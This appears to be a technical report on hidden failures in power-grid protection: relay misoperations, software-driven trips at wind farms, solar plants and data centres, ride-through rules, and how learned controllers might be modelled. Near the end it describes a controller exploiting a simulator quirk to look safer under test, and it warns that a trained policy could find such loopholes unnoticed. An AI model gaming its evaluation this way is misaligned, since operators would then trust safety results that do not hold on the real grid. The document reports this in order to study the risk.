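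"Involved" is a broad term. Chen and colleagues' examples include the relay that tripped on load in 1965, relays that failed to trip in New York in 1977, and incorrect operations in the west in 1996. A simulator that uses p for wrong trips near an outage does not cover the 1977 failures to trip, or the 1965 trip, in which the relay followed its setting.

The choice of events also affects the result. NERC's category 1a, for instance, covers the unexpected loss, "contrary to design", of three or more facilities from a common disturbance. When protection works, a fault usually removes only the faulted equipment, so an event is much more likely to qualify if protection has failed. A high share of misoperations among qualifying events is therefore partly a consequence of the definition.

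Large disturbances also give relays more opportunities to fail. At the 2024 rate of 5.6% per operation, the probability of at least one misoperation among 20 independent operations is

1 − 0.944²⁰ = 0.68

With 24 operations, it is 0.75. Disturbances of this size would therefore produce a figure of about 70% even if the misoperations had not made them larger. The 70 to 75% figure does not measure how often wrong trips spread an outage, though the Idaho disturbance of 1994 and many others show that they can.

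The figure also doesn't measure the chance that a misoperation will lead to a large disturbance. If each of the 34 events that met the criteria in 2024 involved two misoperations, they would account for 68 of the year's 1,085 misoperations, or about 6%. To estimate how much relays contribute to blackouts, researchers would need to compare similar outages with and without a misoperation, including the many that stayed small.

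### Evidence of shared causes

Many recorded misoperations appear to come from causes that could affect several relays, such as how a utility calculates settings, a relay model's design or firmware (its built-in software), and how crews put equipment into service. The simulator, however, multiplies probabilities as though each relay failed independently.

Incorrect settings are the largest concern. ReliabilityFirst counts errors caused by inaccurate modelling as incorrect settings. An engineer normally uses one computer model of the surrounding grid to set many relays, so a wrong line impedance in that model can affect all of them. Texas RE reports that inadequate error checking is a recurring finding in reviews of human errors. A utility that does not check its settings properly is likely to have more than one wrong setting.

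Relay design is another shared cause. Several companies in ReliabilityFirst's region investigated misoperations of capacitor banks, which support voltage, and found that the digital relays in use had a design limitation with ungrounded banks. They also found wrong settings, incorrect wiring, and protection designs that did not allow for switching at the substation. Every relay of that model has the design limitation, so replacing a failed unit with an identical one would not remove it.

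Errors in commissioning, the testing and connection of new equipment, look more like individual slips, such as leaving test switches open, connecting wires wrongly, or loading settings into the wrong relay. But a crew may follow the same inadequate procedure at many substations. WECC recommends commissioning checklists, standard procedures for verifying settings, and a process for managing firmware so that versions are compatible and test results remain valid. The firmware advice is weaker evidence than the capacitor bank findings because it shows that engineers regard firmware as a risk but not how often it has caused several relays to fail.

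These records don't give the probability that relays will fail together. WECC's 41% corresponds to about 87 misoperations from incorrect settings in 2024, an increase of nearly 60% in a year. The same total could result from 87 unrelated mistakes or from a few faulty templates that engineers used repeatedly. Misoperation counts can also include repeated trips of one relay. NERC lists repeat misoperations on the same equipment among the reasons for the Northeast's increase, and ReliabilityFirst warns that utilities risk repeats when they return equipment to service without a thorough diagnosis.

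Yearly totals of misoperations are a poor way to detect shared causes. A wrong setting shared by a hundred relays adds nothing to the total in years when the grid never reaches the state that triggers it. On the western grid, yearly counts from 2020 to 2024 averaged 209 and ranged from 196 to 227, with a standard deviation of 12. Independent misoperations would give a standard deviation of about √209, or 14. The counts therefore look independent, but that does not rule out a shared wrong setting that was never triggered.

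Better data may come from case-by-case analysis. In July 2026, Ndusorouwa reported that a NERC working group planned to publish its first annual misoperation analysis by the end of the year, concentrating on incorrect settings and relay failures. The group was also considering a more detailed reporting form for early 2028 that would make some optional fields compulsory. If the form recorded the firmware version and settings template behind each misoperation, engineers could look for the same defect in relays that had not yet tripped. To estimate p, they would also have to use fault recorders to count the nearby relays that were exposed to each fault but did not trip.

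## What happened when unseen software began to trip equipment?

Since 2016, software in wind turbines, solar inverters and data centres has repeatedly disconnected hundreds or thousands of megawatts after faults that relays had cleared correctly. Most of this software worked as its makers intended, but grid planners had no model of the logic that tripped the equipment. Investigators usually learned about that logic afterwards, by asking owners and manufacturers. The repairs dealt well with the settings that had caused one event, but the next event often came from a different setting or type of equipment.

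### Wind farms with a limit on voltage dips

On 28 September 2016, storms damaged transmission lines in South Australia and caused six voltage dips in about two minutes. Wind turbines should ride through such dips, which means staying connected and returning to normal output once the fault is gone. The turbines did so at first, but at eight wind farms their software limited how many dips they would ride through within two minutes. The turbines cut their output once they exceeded that limit. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which investigated the event, found that nine wind farms lost 456 MW in less than seven seconds.

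The lost wind power was a quarter of the state's demand. Replacement power surged in over the main link from Victoria, and protection disconnected the link 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm reduced its output. Frequency then fell too fast for automatic load shedding to help, and the whole state blacked out.

AEMO learned about the limit from the operators and manufacturers only after the blackout. The simulation models that the wind farms had supplied did not include it, so a planner who simulated six dips would have seen the turbines ride through all of them. AEMO's later simulations showed that South Australia would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept generating.

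The owners soon changed the turbines' settings to raise the limit, and AEMO concluded that this removed the risk of a repeat for the same number of disturbances. A larger number could still exceed the new limit.

### Solar inverters and false frequency readings

A solar inverter converts direct current from the panels into alternating current, and its software calculates the grid's frequency from the voltage waveform. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in California caused a series of faults on high-voltage lines. After one of these faults, solar plants lost nearly 1,200 MW. NERC and WECC traced about 700 MW of this to inverters that had calculated a frequency below 57 hertz and tripped almost instantly, although the grid's actual frequency never fell below about 59.9 hertz.

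A fault can cause such an error by suddenly shifting the timing of the voltage wave. At 60 hertz, the voltage crosses zero every 8.33 milliseconds. If a fault delays one crossing by 10 degrees of the cycle, or 0.46 milliseconds, software that measures only that half-cycle calculates

1 / (2 × 0.00880) = 56.8 hertz

Planners' models used the grid's true frequency, so they did not show the inverters tripping. Most of the remaining loss came from momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current while the voltage is low. NERC also found that some owners had misunderstood its protection standard, which required plants to stay connected within a defined range of conditions. The owners thought that plants had to trip outside that range, but tripping was optional.

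Manufacturers added a delay before the low-frequency trip. In October 2017, another California fire caused faults that interrupted about 900 MW of solar power. NERC found no false frequency trips this time, but some inverters tripped on very brief overvoltages, and others again stopped supplying current.

The same thing happened on a larger scale around Odessa, Texas. A fault on 9 May 2021 cut solar output by 1,112 MW, and a fault on 4 June 2022 cut it by 1,711 MW. NERC investigated both events and identified the main causes, some of which overlapped in 2022.

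| Cause | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter lost track of the timing of the grid's voltage | 389 MW | None |
| Overvoltage at the inverter | 269 MW | 295 MW |
| Momentary cessation | 153 MW | 130 MW |
| Excess alternating current | None | 459 MW |
| Sudden shift in voltage timing, which the inverter treated as a sign of isolation from the grid | None | 385 MW |
| Imbalance in the inverter's internal direct-current voltage | None | 211 MW |

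The largest cause in 2021 did not recur, which suggests that the repairs worked. But the two largest causes in 2022 had not appeared the year before. The plants' models had not predicted either event. Many planning programs track only the average size and angle of the voltage and assume that all three phases behave alike, so they cannot reproduce a trip that depends on a distortion lasting a fraction of a cycle.

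### Early trips in Spain

Some plants also disconnected too early in the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025. In June, the Spanish government's investigating committee reported that rising voltage had caused a chain of disconnections, and that some plants had disconnected before the voltage was high enough for the rules to allow it.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the first large loss, about 355 MW near Granada, to overvoltage protection on the 220-kilovolt side of a transformer. The 400-kilovolt grid on the other side was at about 418 kilovolts, below its limit of 435. A transformer's ratio is adjustable, so the voltage can be too high on one side and acceptable on the other. A planner therefore needs to know both where a relay measures voltage and the value at which it trips.

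### The data centres of July 2024

On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centres in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid within 82 seconds. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a surge arrester had failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent fault. Relays cleared it correctly. Automatic controls then tried to put the line back in service, which is normal because most faults are temporary. They made three attempts, the later ones at each end separately, and each attempt caused another fault. The area had six voltage dips, to between 25 and 40% of normal, which together lasted about a third of a second.

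No utility equipment disconnected the data centres. Their own controls transferred them to backup power, and NERC learned why by talking to the owners. A data centre has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over at once when grid voltage drops. The owners described three kinds of response:

- **Battery UPS:** Batteries supply the load during the dip, and the load returns to the grid almost immediately afterwards.
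- **Rotary UPS:** A flywheel takes over while a diesel engine starts. Staff typically have to return the load to the grid by hand.
- **Dip counter:** Software counts voltage dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three in one minute, it transfers the load to backup power, where it stays until staff reconnect it.

The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW then left the grid and did not return for hours. NERC (2025) called this control philosophy "3 strikes you're out" in a presentation on the event.

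Planners had prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the sudden loss of so much demand. Losing demand pushes frequency and voltage up. Frequency peaked at a harmless 60.047 hertz, but voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators had to switch off capacitor banks to bring it down.

A dip counter also violates the Chen-Thorp-Dobson model's rule that only the first exposure counts. A data centre with a dip counter stays connected through the first two voltage dips and disconnects on the third, so a modeller cannot predict its response to the third dip from its response to the first. All sites with the same setting disconnect at the same time.

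The utility's reclosing times mattered too. If it had waited more than a minute after the first two dips before reclosing again, a counter set to three dips in one minute would not have reached three at that point. NERC recommended that utilities consider voltage-sensitive customers when setting up automatic reclosing.

### A larger repeat in 2026

On 22 July 2026, a similar fault in the same region disconnected about 3,800 MW of data centres, though early reports put the loss at 3,000 MW. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings by PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., and by Dominion, the local utility. A conductor had pulled out of its sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had overheated the connection.

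Dominion's timeline shows almost the same sequence of faults as two years earlier.

| Event | Time after first fault, 2024 | Time after first fault, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt to restore the line | 0.5 seconds | About a second or less |
| Second attempt, one end | 16 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Second attempt, other end | 21 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Third attempt, one end | 76 seconds | 76 seconds |
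| Third attempt, other end | 82 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Main loss of load | 16 seconds (1,260 MW) | 24 seconds (2,970 MW) |

The timing is consistent with dip counters, but the preliminary findings attribute the loss to "voltage ride-through performance" in general. Most of the load returned within 30 minutes, faster than in 2024.

The 2026 event also had a second wave. Voltage rose when the first data centres left the grid, and about a minute later another 1,099 MW transferred to backup power. PJM attributes the second wave to the high voltage, but two more voltage dips in the 15 seconds before it may have contributed. If PJM is right, this was a small cascade that spread through high voltage, whereas low voltage had helped spread the 2003 cascade.

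Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance within limits in nine minutes. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres should not have disconnected for a fault that relays had cleared normally. Since the relays on the line worked, protection statistics would record the largest event of its kind in PJM's history only as correct operations. Misoperation records are therefore even less informative about this kind of control than about relays.

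Similar load losses have also occurred outside Virginia. NERC (2026) reviewed losses at cryptocurrency mines, also during faults that relays had cleared normally. The American Public Power Association (2026), summarising NERC's annual reliability report, reports two data centre load reductions of more than 1,000 MW in 2025 and many of more than 100 MW.

### How engineers repaired the models

The investigations followed much the same procedure. Engineers compared fault recordings with the output of each plant or site, worked out which ones had disconnected and when, and asked owners and manufacturers which function had acted. They then changed the setting, the model or both. This method is slow because engineers have to ask about each design. In March 2025, eight months after the first Virginia event, NERC (2025) still listed understanding the response of "all facilities" as future work.

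A more general remedy is to get a model from the manufacturer. For inverters, this is often a compiled program that contains much of the real control code. The grid company can feed in a voltage and observe the response, but it cannot read the code, which the manufacturer hides to protect trade secrets. Such models usually run in simulators that calculate the full voltage waveform in steps of microseconds. This lets the models reproduce a false frequency reading or a trip caused by a brief overvoltage, if the manufacturer included that protection function and the settings match those at the site.

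Testing can reveal what a sealed model does only in the conditions the tester tries. Suppose an engineer tests a sealed data centre model with ten depths of voltage dip and ten durations. That takes 100 runs, and a dip counter would pass all of them, because each run contains a single dip. To cover every sequence of six such dips, with ten possible intervals between one dip and the next, the engineer would need

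100⁶ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁷ runs

An engineer who knows that dip counters exist can find the limit in a few runs. Disclosure and testing therefore work best together, because the engineer can use a short description of the logic to choose which sequences to test.

Regulators have turned some of this work into formal requirements. FERC ordered NERC to write standards for wind, solar and battery plants on data sharing, model validation, planning studies and performance, citing twelve NERC reports on how inverters had behaved in disturbances (FERC, 2026). In February 2026, almost ten years after Blue Cut, FERC approved a standard on verifying models (Henry, 2026, *August 2026 NERC Update*).

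### Ride-through rules

A ride-through rule limits what hidden software may do, so the grid operator does not need to read the code. It specifies the voltages and frequencies at which equipment must stay connected, and for how long. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) sets these minimum times for data centres of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more.

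| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| 110 to 120% | 1 second |
| 90 to 110% | Unlimited |
| 80 to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50 to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

A site must return to at least 90% of the power it drew before the dip within two seconds of the voltage recovering. The longest of the six voltage dips in July 2024 lasted 0.066 seconds, so this rule would have required the data centres to ride through all of them.

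The draft also bans schemes that disconnect a site solely because of the number of dips. A site whose equipment needs such a scheme must still ride through at least six dips in 90 seconds. That minimum would have just covered the 2024 fault, which caused six dips in 82 seconds, and the 2026 fault, which caused six in 81. But if a storm damaged two lines with the same reclosing sequence, there could be twelve dips in 90 seconds, and a site under the exception could legally disconnect.

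Some limits on repeated dips have a physical basis. Mali and Davis (2026), in *Reliability Compliance Update*, describe a proposed exception to the standard for wind, solar and battery plants. The exception, which also covers repeated dips, applies to certain plants that connect through high-voltage direct-current links. During a dip, such a link burns off surplus energy in a device called a chopper, which can absorb a limited amount of heat before it has to cool. A rule that ignored this limit would require the equipment to do something it cannot do.

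The PJM draft has other gaps. It lets cooling equipment disconnect when voltage falls below 35% of normal, as it may have done in parts of Virginia in 2024, and a data centre cannot run its servers for long without cooling. It also lets a site disconnect once voltage has stayed between 110 and 120% of normal for a second. If enough sites disconnected for some other reason and pushed the voltage that high, the rule would permit a second wave of disconnections like the one in 2026.

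PJM filed its proposal with FERC on 16 November 2026 (PJM, 2026). Under the September draft, most existing sites would have until at least November 2027 to comply. National rules will take longer. In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), FERC gave NERC until 31 December 2026 to submit its first mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads. NERC submitted a proposal in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). But according to Wharton's presentation, this first phase will not set minimum ride-through times, which NERC expects to add in 2027.

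### NERC's alert of May 2026

In April 2026, NERC's board approved a Level 3 alert, the strongest kind it issues, to get utilities to act before the standards were ready. The resolution, printed in NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), states that planning studies had failed to predict numerous losses of computational load since 2022. A survey of grid companies had also shown that they generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads.

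NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), issued on 4 May, lists seven essential actions:

1. Collect detailed data for modelling each site, including UPS settings, protection settings, and the voltage and delay at which it reconnects.
2. Study which faults could disconnect many sites at once, and add those losses to planning studies.
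3. Review a site again when its load grows, its settings change or its owner puts it to a different use.
4. Test new sites before they enter service, and check their models against what was built.
5. Obtain the sites' protection settings and correct problems that would make them leave after ordinary faults.
6. Install recorders that capture how each site responds to disturbances.
7. Set up direct communication between grid operators and data centres.

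For the first action, planners should use at least the standard model PERC1 (Power Electronic Reconnecting and Ceasing), which represents a load that stops drawing power at low voltage and later resumes. Planners can see and change its settings, unlike those of a sealed vendor model, but it can be only as accurate as the data that owners provide.

The alert has two weaknesses. It is addressed to grid companies, which had to report their progress by 3 August but face no penalty for failing to act. Data centres, which own the controls, were not yet subject to NERC's standards. The suggested tests are also milder than a real fault. They include raising and lowering the voltage by at least 10% where possible, but the dips in 2024 lowered it by 60 to 75%. A site could pass this voltage test with its dip counter still active, so the settings collected under the first and fifth actions matter more.

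The July 2026 event shows that the alert had not yet solved the problem. But the event came twelve days before the reporting deadline, so it is too early to conclude that the seven actions do not work.

### Did the repairs anticipate the next failure?

Most of the repairs addressed the specific failure that had just occurred. After the Blue Cut fire, manufacturers fixed the false frequency trip, but the next fire exposed overvoltage trips. After the first Odessa event, one cause of trips disappeared and others replaced it. PJM's exception for dip counters requires almost exactly the number of dips that occurred in 2024.

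The lessons also spread slowly between industries. AEMO published its findings on the wind farms' voltage-dip limits in 2017. Seven years later, American planners did not know that data centres in Virginia had similar logic, although a search for any device that counts voltage dips might have found it. Wind farms and data centres have different owners, suppliers and regulators, and the earlier repairs applied only to generators.

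Some of the newer measures are preventive. PJM's draft prohibits data centres from disconnecting on an instantaneous frequency reading, and requires fast overvoltage protection to measure for at least one full cycle. These rules address problems much like those solar inverters had in 2016 and 2017, but neither problem was the reported cause of the Virginia events. NERC's request to restudy a site whenever its settings change could also catch an error before a fault exposes it.

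Industry can reasonably argue that disclosure and testing work. Once engineers knew about a harmful setting, they could often correct it quickly, as the Australian wind farms did, and the false frequency trips of Blue Cut did not recur in 2017. Engineers removed old causes even as new ones appeared. An inverter has a limited number of protection functions, so if a manufacturer disclosed all of them, grid operators could avoid discovering them one event at a time. Grid operators can also disclose what they learn. At NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026), the Texas grid operator ERCOT presented its record of large loads lost after faults since 2023, along with proposed ride-through requirements. A PJM engineer quoted by the American Public Power Association suggested that some existing data centres could comply by adjusting their current operating settings, without new equipment.

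In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, Cooper (2026) argues that firm rules can protect the grid without slowing construction, citing the first sites built to a new Texas standard. Cooper runs ON.energy, a vendor in this market. The sites show that developers are willing to build to such a rule, but the sites were not due to start operating until November 2026 and had not yet faced a real sequence of faults.

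Disclosure is also less effective when many sites share a design. A utility could receive accurate settings for each site, study the sites one at a time, approve them all, and still lose thousands of megawatts at once. The second of NERC's seven actions addresses this by asking planners to look for faults that would disconnect many sites together. It will work only if planners simulate repeated faults and the overvoltage that follows a large loss of load, as well as the single clean fault that most of these controls already ride through.

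## What carries over to learned controllers?

Much of the hidden-failure method carries over to learned controllers. A modeller can still define when a controller is exposed, assign a probability that it will then act wrongly, and simulate what follows. The assumption that devices fail independently does not carry over, because many sites may run the same trained network. Nobody has the data to estimate the probability of a wrong action, so such a model can help compare safeguards but cannot show how likely a blackout is.

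### Where learned controllers run today

American grid companies mostly use machine learning to advise people, not to operate equipment. Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that PJM is "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid", and lists uses such as forecasting, outage planning and operator training. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) also describes decision support for operators. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Energy Department is funding more such tools.

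In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) of Idaho National Laboratory report that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous control. They also describe an exception at Entergy Louisiana, where a system that uses smart-meter data has reportedly prevented 536 outages by rerouting power automatically and isolating problems.

Chinese companies appear to have gone further. According to Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026), an AI platform launched in July handles forecasting, dispatch and market trading for a 10-gigawatt complex of hydropower, wind and solar plants in Sichuan. In Shenzhen, a large model has filtered alarms and checked switching orders for a year, and this year it also became part of the system that restores power after local faults, according to *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年*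 (2026) in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报. Neither report explains how much the software may do without a dispatcher's approval. 朱 (2026), in *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*, describes a plan from South China University of Technology in which language-model agents start as assistants for single tasks and eventually coordinate the whole dispatch process under human supervision.

More ambitious controllers exist mainly in simulation. Researchers usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated grid and adjusts itself to raise a score. In *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026), such a controller cut frequency fluctuations by an average of 53% on a simplified model of the British grid, but its developers had not fully validated it with existing dispatch systems. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark designed with grid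 operators, reports that existing methods struggle with long-term goals and hard physical limits. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the gap between test cases and real grids a significant remaining challenge.

Cascade researchers usually study learned controllers as a way to limit cascades. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to cascades that unfold in several stages. In *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026), a trained network predicts the consequences of each possible action five steps ahead, and the resulting controller has far fewer cascades than doing nothing. Other recent work models the grid without a learned controller. For example, the simulator in *Flipping the Coins* (2026)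 opens every line whose load reaches its rating. Cascade studies that give the learned controller its own probability of acting wrongly are hard to find.

### A hidden-failure model of a learned controller

The model below is a construction for illustration. Nobody has fitted it to a real controller, and every number in it is an assumption. It concerns a policy that runs at many sites, such as large batteries, and sets how much power each one draws or supplies. One run goes through these steps:

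1. Trip a line at random and calculate the flows and voltages.
2. Check whether the grid is now in a state outside the range covered by the policy's training. If so, every site that experiences this state is exposed.
3. Decide at random whether a common cause makes all the exposed sites act wrongly together. If not, decide for each site separately.
4. For each site that acts wrongly, draw an action from a list of possible wrong actions.
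5. Recalculate the flows and voltages, trip any overloaded lines, and return to step 2 until nothing more changes.
6. Record the lost load and the probability of the sequence.

One event can expose every site that has a learned controller, because a drop in frequency reaches the whole interconnected grid almost at once. In the Chen-Thorp-Dobson model, an outage exposes only adjacent lines. A model of learned controllers also needs more than DC load flow, which cannot show when voltage leaves the controllers' training range.

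That range is hard to define. Checking each measurement separately is not enough, since the training data might include heavy load and low voltage but never both together. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a measure based on the policy's uncertainty. Several neural networks predict the long-run score of an action, and strong disagreement among them suggests that the state is unfamiliar. In tests on a simulated low-voltage network with 907 buses, a randomly chosen unfamiliar episode had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 97 to 99% of the time.

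Simpler detectors, which measure only how unusual the readings are, did almost as well at this, but they did not predict which unfamiliar episodes would go badly. Zhang's score had a rank correlation of 0.61 (1 would be a perfect ranking) with the reward the policy lost compared with a reference controller, while the simpler detectors had slightly negative correlations. A modeller could therefore use a score like Zhang's both to decide when a site is exposed and to make the error probability rise with stress. So far, the evidence comes only from simulation.

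For step 3, let x measure stress, from 0 at the edge of the training range to 1 in the most extreme state that the modeller considers. A simple rule for q, the probability that an exposed site acts wrongly, is

q = 0.001 × 100^x

This gives 0.001 at the edge, 0.01 halfway and 0.1 at the far end. No data support this curve over any other, so the modeller has to vary both numbers in it.

The curve starts low because learned controllers can handle some unfamiliar states. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, trained a voltage controller on a model of the New England grid and then tested it on ten outages that were not used in training. It corrected the voltage in one step in every test. However, the new outages were of the same general kind as the old ones, with one or two components out of service,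 so the test was mild compared with the conditions during the blackout of 14 August 2003.

The rule that only the first exposure counts has to change as well, because a policy that responds well to one unfamiliar state may respond badly to the next. If the state changes every five minutes and each change brings a fresh 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error within an hour is

1 − 0.99¹² = 0.11

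If one draw settles the whole event, the chance is 1%. The modeller has to try both.

The list in step 4 is fairly easy to write because a controller can send only the commands that its interface allows. For a battery, the list might include disconnecting, charging at full power during a shortage, switching rapidly between charging and discharging, and doing nothing when the grid needs help. Training can produce behaviour that nobody intended. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for a factory's heating network that frequently switched a heat store between charging and discharging and never used one of the two generating units. This happened to keep the system stable but did not take advantage of changing energy prices. Since nobody knows how likely each wrong action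 is, the modeller can first give them equal weight, then get an upper bound by assuming the worst one every time.

### Twenty sites with one policy

Suppose that twenty 200 MW batteries run the same policy, and that the area can survive the sudden loss of 900 MW. Four wrong disconnections do no lasting harm, but five black out the area. At the present level of stress, each site errs with a probability of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the probability of exactly r errors is

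P(r) = [20! / (r! (20 − r)!)] × 0.01^r × 0.99^(20−r)

There are 15,504 ways to choose five sites out of twenty, so the probability of exactly five errors is 15,504 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵, or 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. Adding the terms for six or more errors brings the total to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, about one in 730,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each site's error probability comes from a cause common to all twenty, such as a gap in the training data. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. The common cause acts with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and makes every site err. Otherwise, the sites err independently with a probability of 0.009 each, and five or more do so with a probability of 8.2 × 10⁻⁷. The total probability of losing the area is

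0.001 + 0.999 × (8.2 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 0.001

This is about 730 times the figure for independent errors, although each site errs as often as before. The exact share of errors with a common cause matters less than whether there are any. With a common share of 1% instead of 10%, the result is one in 10,000, still more than 70 times the independent figure. The common cause remains the main risk unless its share falls below about 0.014%, or one error in 7,000.

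Better training also reduces risk less when errors have a common cause. Reducing each site's error probability from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the risk from independent errors about 90,000 times smaller, because five errors have to coincide, but makes the risk from a common cause only ten times smaller.

A full grid model has no such formula, so the modeller would use importance sampling and would have to make the common cause artificially likely, along with the individual errors. If the program raises only the probabilities of the individual errors and leaves that of the common cause at 0.001, there is a 37% chance that the common cause never occurs in 1,000 runs. The program would then estimate the risk at about one in a million, roughly a thousand times too low, and the modeller could not detect the mistake from the output. If the program instead triggers the common cause in half of all runs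 and gives each of those runs a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, the estimate is right.

### Where the comparison with relays fails

A relay has a narrow purpose, so an investigator can usually work out whether it should have tripped. A learned controller is trained to maximize a score that may combine cost, wear and security of supply, and the choice of score affects how well it handles outages. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) compares policies trained on one goal with policies trained on several, in a simulated grid that loses lines at random. With moderately frequent outages, the multi-goal policies kept the grid running almost 40% longer. An error probability measured for one policy may therefore be wrong for another that does the same job on the same grid.

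A relay also has only two options at any moment, to trip or to hold. The factory controller can put each of four devices into one of three states every three minutes, which gives up to 81 choices each time and about 10³⁸ possible sequences in an hour. Early choices can also rule out later ones. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 grid-control competition in which a controller that switches a line cannot switch it again for three steps, or 15 minutes. A switch that looks harmless may therefore block the action that the grid needs ten minutes later. To represent this, a modeller would have to sample whole sequences of wrong actions, and nobody has a list of such sequences.

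Relays often share a design, but engineers normally calculate settings for each one, whereas copies of a learned policy can be identical. Stewart and colleagues mention Itron's smart-meter platform, which supports more than 13 million devices and is gaining the hardware to run AI models inside the meter. If one vendor sent the same faulty model to even a small part of such a fleet, close to 100% of the errors would be shared across the affected devices.

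Shared weights also make an error-free record weaker evidence of reliability. Suppose that twenty sites with copies of the same controller go through ten periods of stress without an error. If these count as 200 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that the error probability is below 1.5%. If all the copies tend to err together, there have been only ten trials, and we can be 95% confident only that the probability is below 26%.

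Retraining makes even this evidence out of date. Lademann and colleagues point out that new equipment, ageing or a change in energy prices may require a new round of training, and the result is in effect a new controller with no history. To reduce simulated attacks, the competition entry kept certain lines out of service, and a retraining step chose between two sets of lines by testing them on only ten scenarios. The alternative set replaced the original in the validation phase, where it led by 16.5 points, but not in the final phase, where it trailed by 4.2 points, so the same program protected the grid differently in the two phases.

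Learned controllers also have no record comparable to the misoperation reports for relays, and some will build one slowly because they rarely act. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes a design in which a gate keeps the controller idle while the grid is in its target state. Such a controller could run for years without incident and make very few real decisions, perhaps none in an extreme state.

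### Why not run the trained network in the simulator?

Learned controllers are easier to model than relays in one respect. If the owner shares the trained network, a simulator can run it directly, feeding it voltages and flows and carrying out its commands, whereas a relay's corroded contact cannot be copied into a simulator. The owner could also supply a sealed model, as inverter makers do. The modeller would not have to guess how often the controller errs, or add a separate term for errors shared across sites, because every simulated site would run the same weights.

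This is a good reason to use the real network wherever possible. But the network's behaviour in a simulator is only as realistic as its inputs, and the factory study shows how much can change on real equipment. Lademann and colleagues describe a controller trained in a simulator that was calibrated with measurements from the plant. The table compares the controller with the plant's existing rules.

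| | Simulation, 90 days | Real plant, 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature shortfall, existing rules | 1.1 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| Temperature shortfall, learned controller | 0.9 degrees | 3.5 degrees |
| Operating cost per kilowatt-hour, existing rules | 8.8 cents | 8.3 cents |
| Operating cost per kilowatt-hour, learned controller | 7.2 cents | 8.6 cents |

The learned controller was better on both measures in simulation but worse on both at the plant. The real trials were short and began from different conditions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Part of the problem is that manufacturers often do not provide details of their equipment's local control logic. A grid simulator would have the same difficulty, because the modeller would have to guess the logic of the other controls around the learned controller.

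A controller can also exploit a simulator's quirks. The competition that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered uses simulated attacks to disconnect lines, but it cancels an attack on a region if one of the lines eligible for attack there is already out of service. The team's controller therefore tried to keep one such line disconnected in each of the three regions. With this switched off, attacks across 764 test scenarios rose from 62 to 2,378, and the number of scenarios completed fell from 706 to 679. A real attacker could choose another line. The team built this trick deliberately and explained it, and its controller relied on optimisation rather than learning. A policy trained by trial and error could find a similar loophole without anyone noticing, and it would look safer in simulation than it was.

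The installed version of a controller may also differ from the tested one. The team's program estimates how power will shift when a line goes out. In local tests, it updated these estimates as the grid's layout changed. On the competition's platform, the estimates stayed at their starting values because the program read them from an object that the platform did not update. A modeller who ran the team's local version would have missed this.

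If the simulation runs the real network, the random term would therefore only have to cover differences between the simulated controller and the installed one. Importance sampling would still be needed, but the program would use it to search for rare grid states in which the network acts wrongly, instead of making errors artificially common.

### Is "failure" the right word?

Most of the relays that spread the 2003 blackout did what their owners had set them to do, so a model that treats their trips as random failures misclassifies them. Failures are even harder to distinguish from intended behaviour in a learned controller. An engineer can compare a relay's behaviour with its setting, but a trained network always produces the output that its weights determine, so comparing its output with its weights can't reveal a failure.

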